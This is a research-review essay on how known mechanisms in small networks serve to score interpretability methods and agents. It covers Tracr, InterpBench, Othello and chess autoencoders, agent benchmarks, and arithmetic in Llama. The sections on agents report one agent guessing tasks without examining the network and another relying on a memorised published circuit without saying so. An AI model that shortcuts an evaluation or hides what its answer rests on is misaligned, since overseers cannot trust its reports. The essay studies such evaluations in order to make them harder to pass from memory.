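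The reply sets a reasonable standard, but researchers have to check whether rival explanations meet it. Small networks suit this work because researchers can often list the rival explanations and find an intervention for which those explanations predict different results. A defensible answer key for a particular network would list the claims that pass such tests, state their level of detail, and mark the rest as undecided. For the XOR circuit, it would include the three levels of each hidden neuron. It would leave undecided which of the two second-layer neurons the output depends on until someone swaps neuron 4's value between runs.

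## How well do these networks serve to score interpretability methods and agents?

Three kinds of test network trade certainty about the mechanism against realism in different ways.

| Kind of network | Why researchers know the mechanism | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled (Tracr) | They wrote the program that became the weights | Poor: most weights are zero |
| Constrained in training (InterpBench) | Training penalised departures from a chosen program | Better: weights look like those of trained networks |
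| Trained in the ordinary way | Somebody analysed the network afterwards | Good as to training, though the networks are small and do one task |

### Compiling a mechanism and training one in

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program takes a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "cxa", the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the resulting network, an MLP marks every "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

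The network's mechanism is known with certainty, but Gupta and colleagues object that the network looks nothing like a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and no two quantities share neurons. A method tuned on such networks could succeed just by detecting which parts are nonzero.

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs, using an existing technique called interchange intervention training. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the transformer. During training, they replaced the value of one step with its value from another input, made the same replacement in the matching part of the transformer, and penalised any difference between the program's output and the transformer's.

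The technique has a gap, because it never tests the parts that have no assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3x and then adds 2. A network could compute

m + u + v + 2, where m = 3x, u = x and v = −x

and only m has an assigned step. For x = 1 the output is 5, as it should be. Replacing m with its value at x = 4 gives 14, which is also what the program gives. But replacing u alone with its value at x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, so the network depends on a part that the program doesn't mention. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change of this kind. They trained each of their 16 main networks until both kinds of replacement gave the right result on every validation example.

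One test of realism compared a weight matrix across three networks that compute the fraction of "x"s: one constrained, one ordinarily trained and one compiled. The constrained network's distribution of weights was close to the ordinary network's, while the compiled network's was very different. A second test ran ACDC, an automated circuit finder, on 11 tasks and ablated whatever it rejected. The constrained networks' remaining accuracy tracked the ordinary networks' more closely than the compiled networks' did. This is fair evidence that the constrained networks are more realistic than the compiled ones, though two networks can have similar distributions of weights and arrange those weights quite differently.

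The constraint also had side effects. The gradients in these networks were very small, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be why two kinds of gradient-based method did badly. ACDC, which uses interventions instead, clearly beat one of them, subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison had found little difference between the two. Part of that gap may therefore come from how the test networks were made. Another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients do not always make such methods fail. When the team set components to zero instead of swapping in values from other inputs, some components outside the supposed circuit did affect the output, so the ground truth is most reliable for the kind of intervention used in training.

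### Sparse autoencoders on board games

Each InterpBench network performs one small task, so it has too few features to test a sparse autoencoder properly. Networks trained on board games work better for this, because the list of moves determines the state of every square.

A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂, … are the same for every input, but training pushes most of the strengths f₁, f₂, … to zero on any one input. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for something they can understand. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder is trained without labels, so it could in principle find things nobody thought to look for.

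Early results on Othello were discouraging. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which doesn't require tracking colours. The network in that experiment was weak and predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time. Changing the autoencoder and the layer later raised the count to 33.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two networks, one for Othello and one for chess, and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they listed the facts that each feature indicated with at least 95% precision, then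 rebuilt boards from new games by combining the facts for all the active features.

The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose square B4 is "yours" in 40 of 100 positions, and a feature is active in 10 of those 40 and nowhere else. The feature has no false positives, but it misses 30 positions, so its F1 score is only 0.4. Four such features, each covering a different 10 positions, would still reconstruct the square perfectly.

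| Best result | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Together, the autoencoders' features contain most of the information about the board, but usually not as one feature per fact. This may also partly explain the poor result in the earlier report, which looked for single features. The known answers also helped distinguish autoencoders with 4,096 features from those with 8,192. The two sizes did equally well on the usual measures, which need no answer key, but the larger autoencoders did better on both board scores.

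Cao and colleagues found that the software for scoring Othello coverage leaves out the 64 facts about empty squares but still divides by all 192, so no autoencoder can score above 128/192, or 0.667. If the published autoencoder score of 0.52 was calculated this way, the corrected score is about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the limit, so it can't be on the same scale as the 0.52, and the table probably exaggerates the gap between them.

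Cao and colleagues also compared eight types of autoencoder, choosing versions with similar numbers of active features. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Five of the eight came from Karvonen and colleagues, who had prepared the activations differently, so the type of autoencoder may not account for the whole range.

A low score can also mean that the answer key is incomplete. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, tries to describe features of a network for 6×6 Othello with decision trees over a list of game properties. The trees matched 35.8% of autoencoder features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last. The main obstacle was the list of properties, which had no adequate terms for 13–20% of features. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors autoencoders over probes on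 Othello because probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. A score based on the 64 squares can't settle which method is better, because it gives no credit for real features that aren't about a single square.

### Agents that explain circuits

Researchers have begun to let language-model agents run the whole investigation, including forming hypotheses, writing code and running experiments. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a benchmark for this from 84 InterpBench networks (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, June 2026). An agent receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five role labels, describe what the component does, and work out the task. The benchmark has 163 components, and the answers come from the original programs.

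The agents examined one component at a time. They made observations, proposed a hypothesis and tested it by intervention, trying up to three hypotheses per component. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model, and used interventions to work out the reference answers themselves.

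| Measurement | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama components described correctly, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | 1 | Not tested |

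The role-label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label, and an agent that always gave it would score 44%. The written descriptions are a harder test. Most failures came after an agent had formed a reasonable hypothesis, when it planned an incomplete test or wrote code that crashed. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are better evidence about the benchmark than about what agents can do now.

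Gemini's descriptions were the best on the benchmark but by far the worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components in one circuit is a small sample, but the drop is still a reason not to choose an agent by its score on constrained networks.

The scores also depend little on whether the agent does experiments. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 still identified 60%. They then gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of them. In four, it never loaded the network and guessed from the examples. An agent can often work out the task ground truth from inputs and outputs alone, so identifying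 the task is weak evidence that it understood the mechanism.

### When the answer is already published

An agent may also know the answer before it starts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with human experts on six published circuit analyses. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14 tool calls per component and then grouped components with similar roles. Another language model matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

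The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did the same model when it answered in one pass from a fixed set of results and could not design experiments. The matching was also fairly lenient, since each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew, without running any experiments, about the circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. It listed particular attention heads and their roles. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so its reports would not have revealed that it might be relying on memory. Its answers weren't perfect either, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation.

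To test how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed about 70%, then fell substantially, so the agent was using the experiments to some extent. Accuracy may have held steady below 70% because the agent relied on memory or because it could see the pattern through the noise, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two.

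The human answers also had faults. One paper labelled an attention head in the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that refused to use the label would have lost marks for a reasonable judgement.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. A grouping scores well, on a scale from −1 to 1, when exchanges within groups do less damage than exchanges between groups. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. On a task about acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the experts' 0.16. The agent's score was the best of many attempts, but it suggests that the published answer isn't always the best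 available. But the score only checks which heads belong together, so a correct grouping could still come with a wrong explanation.

The risk that an agent has memorised the answer is especially high for these small networks. The clock algorithm has been public since 2022, and many later papers repeat its formulas. An agent told only that a transformer adds modulo 113 could write a fluent and mostly correct account of how it works, including the trigonometric identities, without examining the weights.

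### Scoring an agent that calls a pizza a clock

Suppose an agent reports that Model A, the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues identified as using the pizza algorithm, uses the clock algorithm. The agent would be wrong if scored only against the published label, but right if scored against the general scheme of McCracken and colleagues, in which a network adds up waves that all peak at the right answer, because the clock algorithm is one version of that scheme.

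A third option is to compare the logits that the agent's account predicts with the network's real logits. The clock and pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The table shows the support from Model A's frequency-17 circle for three sums that equal 40.

| Sum | a − b | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 23 + 17 | 6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 33 + 7 | 26 | 1 | 0.03 |

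A tester who used only sums like 20 + 20 would find nothing wrong with the agent's report. Averaged over all sums, the report still looks roughly right, because the clock formula explains about three-quarters of the variance in an isolated circle's logits. The report fails badly on sums like 33 + 7, which is consistent with the errors Model A makes when only one circle is left.

The comparison also depends on isolating the circle. Yip and colleagues found that companion circles can make the clock formula fit a pizza network's complete logits better, so a tester who relied on the complete logits could wrongly rank the clock formula above the correct one.

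The word "clock" is too vague to score. The agent may mean that the logits contain waves in a + b, which is true of Model A, or that the strength of those waves doesn't depend on a − b, which is false. A fair test would make the agent state which it is claiming, then score each claim separately.

### Making the tests harder to pass from memory

Training each test network from a new random seed is an easy way to catch an agent that recites the five key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' network, because these frequencies change from seed to seed. It won't catch an agent that recites the general explanation and then finds the new frequencies with a Fourier transform. A better test would include some networks with constant attention and some with ordinary attention, without revealing which is which, because an agent working from memory would tend to describe them all in the same way.

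Unpublished tasks provide stronger protection, which is why Khan and colleagues left the name-completion task out of their benchmark. The drawback is that someone must first work out an explanation of each new ordinarily trained network, and this can be hard even for networks with a few hundred weights, such as those in AlgZoo. Constrained networks come with a known explanation but are less realistic, as described above.

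Each network also needs its own label, based on measurements of that network. For modular addition, the measurements could include the network's frequencies, its distance irrelevance and its accuracy at each value of a − b when only one circle is left.

The agent should also have to predict the results of interventions before seeing them. Guessing from the task description would then help much less, and the score would reward experimental work, which current benchmarks mostly don't measure. The plausible explanations must predict different results for these interventions, which they did not for the ones Stander and colleagues ran on permutation networks.

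Finally, agents need a way to challenge the answer key, since testers using a key that contains only "clock" can mark a correct report wrong. The testers could let the agent name an experiment for which its account and the key predict different results, then run the experiment and mark the report accordingly. They would have to set this rule beforehand, or they could be tempted to excuse any wrong answer that sounded clever.

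### Addition in large language models

This matters more if large models compute in similar ways. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in many language models and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model. The period is how far one must count before the wave repeats.

However, they found the same peaks in a count of how often each number appears in text, with no model involved. Peaks can also appear when the embeddings are useless for modular arithmetic. As a toy case, suppose a model stores each even number n as 50n and each odd number as one more than the stored value of the even number below it, which gives 0, 1, 100, 101, 200, 201 and so on. The stored values of odd numbers are on average 1 higher than those of even numbers, which produces a peak at period 2, but no single cut-off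 separates odd from even.

Something similar happened in real models. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the larger Fourier peak at period 10, but linear probes could read a number's last digit from them no better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, the probes scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues list the 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred too much from peaks. That is a little unfair, since that study also tested its account by intervention, but the warning applies to anyone who relies on the Fourier transform alone.

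They also trained transformers only on addition. The models read long numbers in blocks of three digits, so they had to add the last blocks modulo 1,000. For 789 + 654, for example, they had to write 443 and carry 1. Models trained on numbers of up to nine digits all developed usable waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number and every sum fitted in one block, the task no longer involved a modulus, and the results varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

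In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Although it represents the months on a circle, it doesn't add modulo 12 by moving round that circle, as one might guess from the small networks.

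The evidence is mostly causal. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. They traced most of the addition in one layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

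Much of this resembles what the small networks do. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), and the outputs of each group add up to a point on a circle whose angle gives the sum. Llama's neurons can also multiply two weighted sums directly. On questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one factor for the starting point and the other for the number of steps, which is closer to the clock algorithm's multiplication than to the pizza algorithm's averaging.

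The study covers one model and does not explain how 14 becomes February. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites two other accounts of arithmetic in language models. In one, models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and in the other, they add by manipulating numbers arranged on a helix. These accounts may describe different parts of one process, since a helix combines circles with a straight line for size, but nobody seems to have tested them against each other on the same model.

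The small networks suggested the right kind of component to look for in Llama but the wrong period, so a researcher who looked only for waves that repeat every 12 months would have missed the addition.
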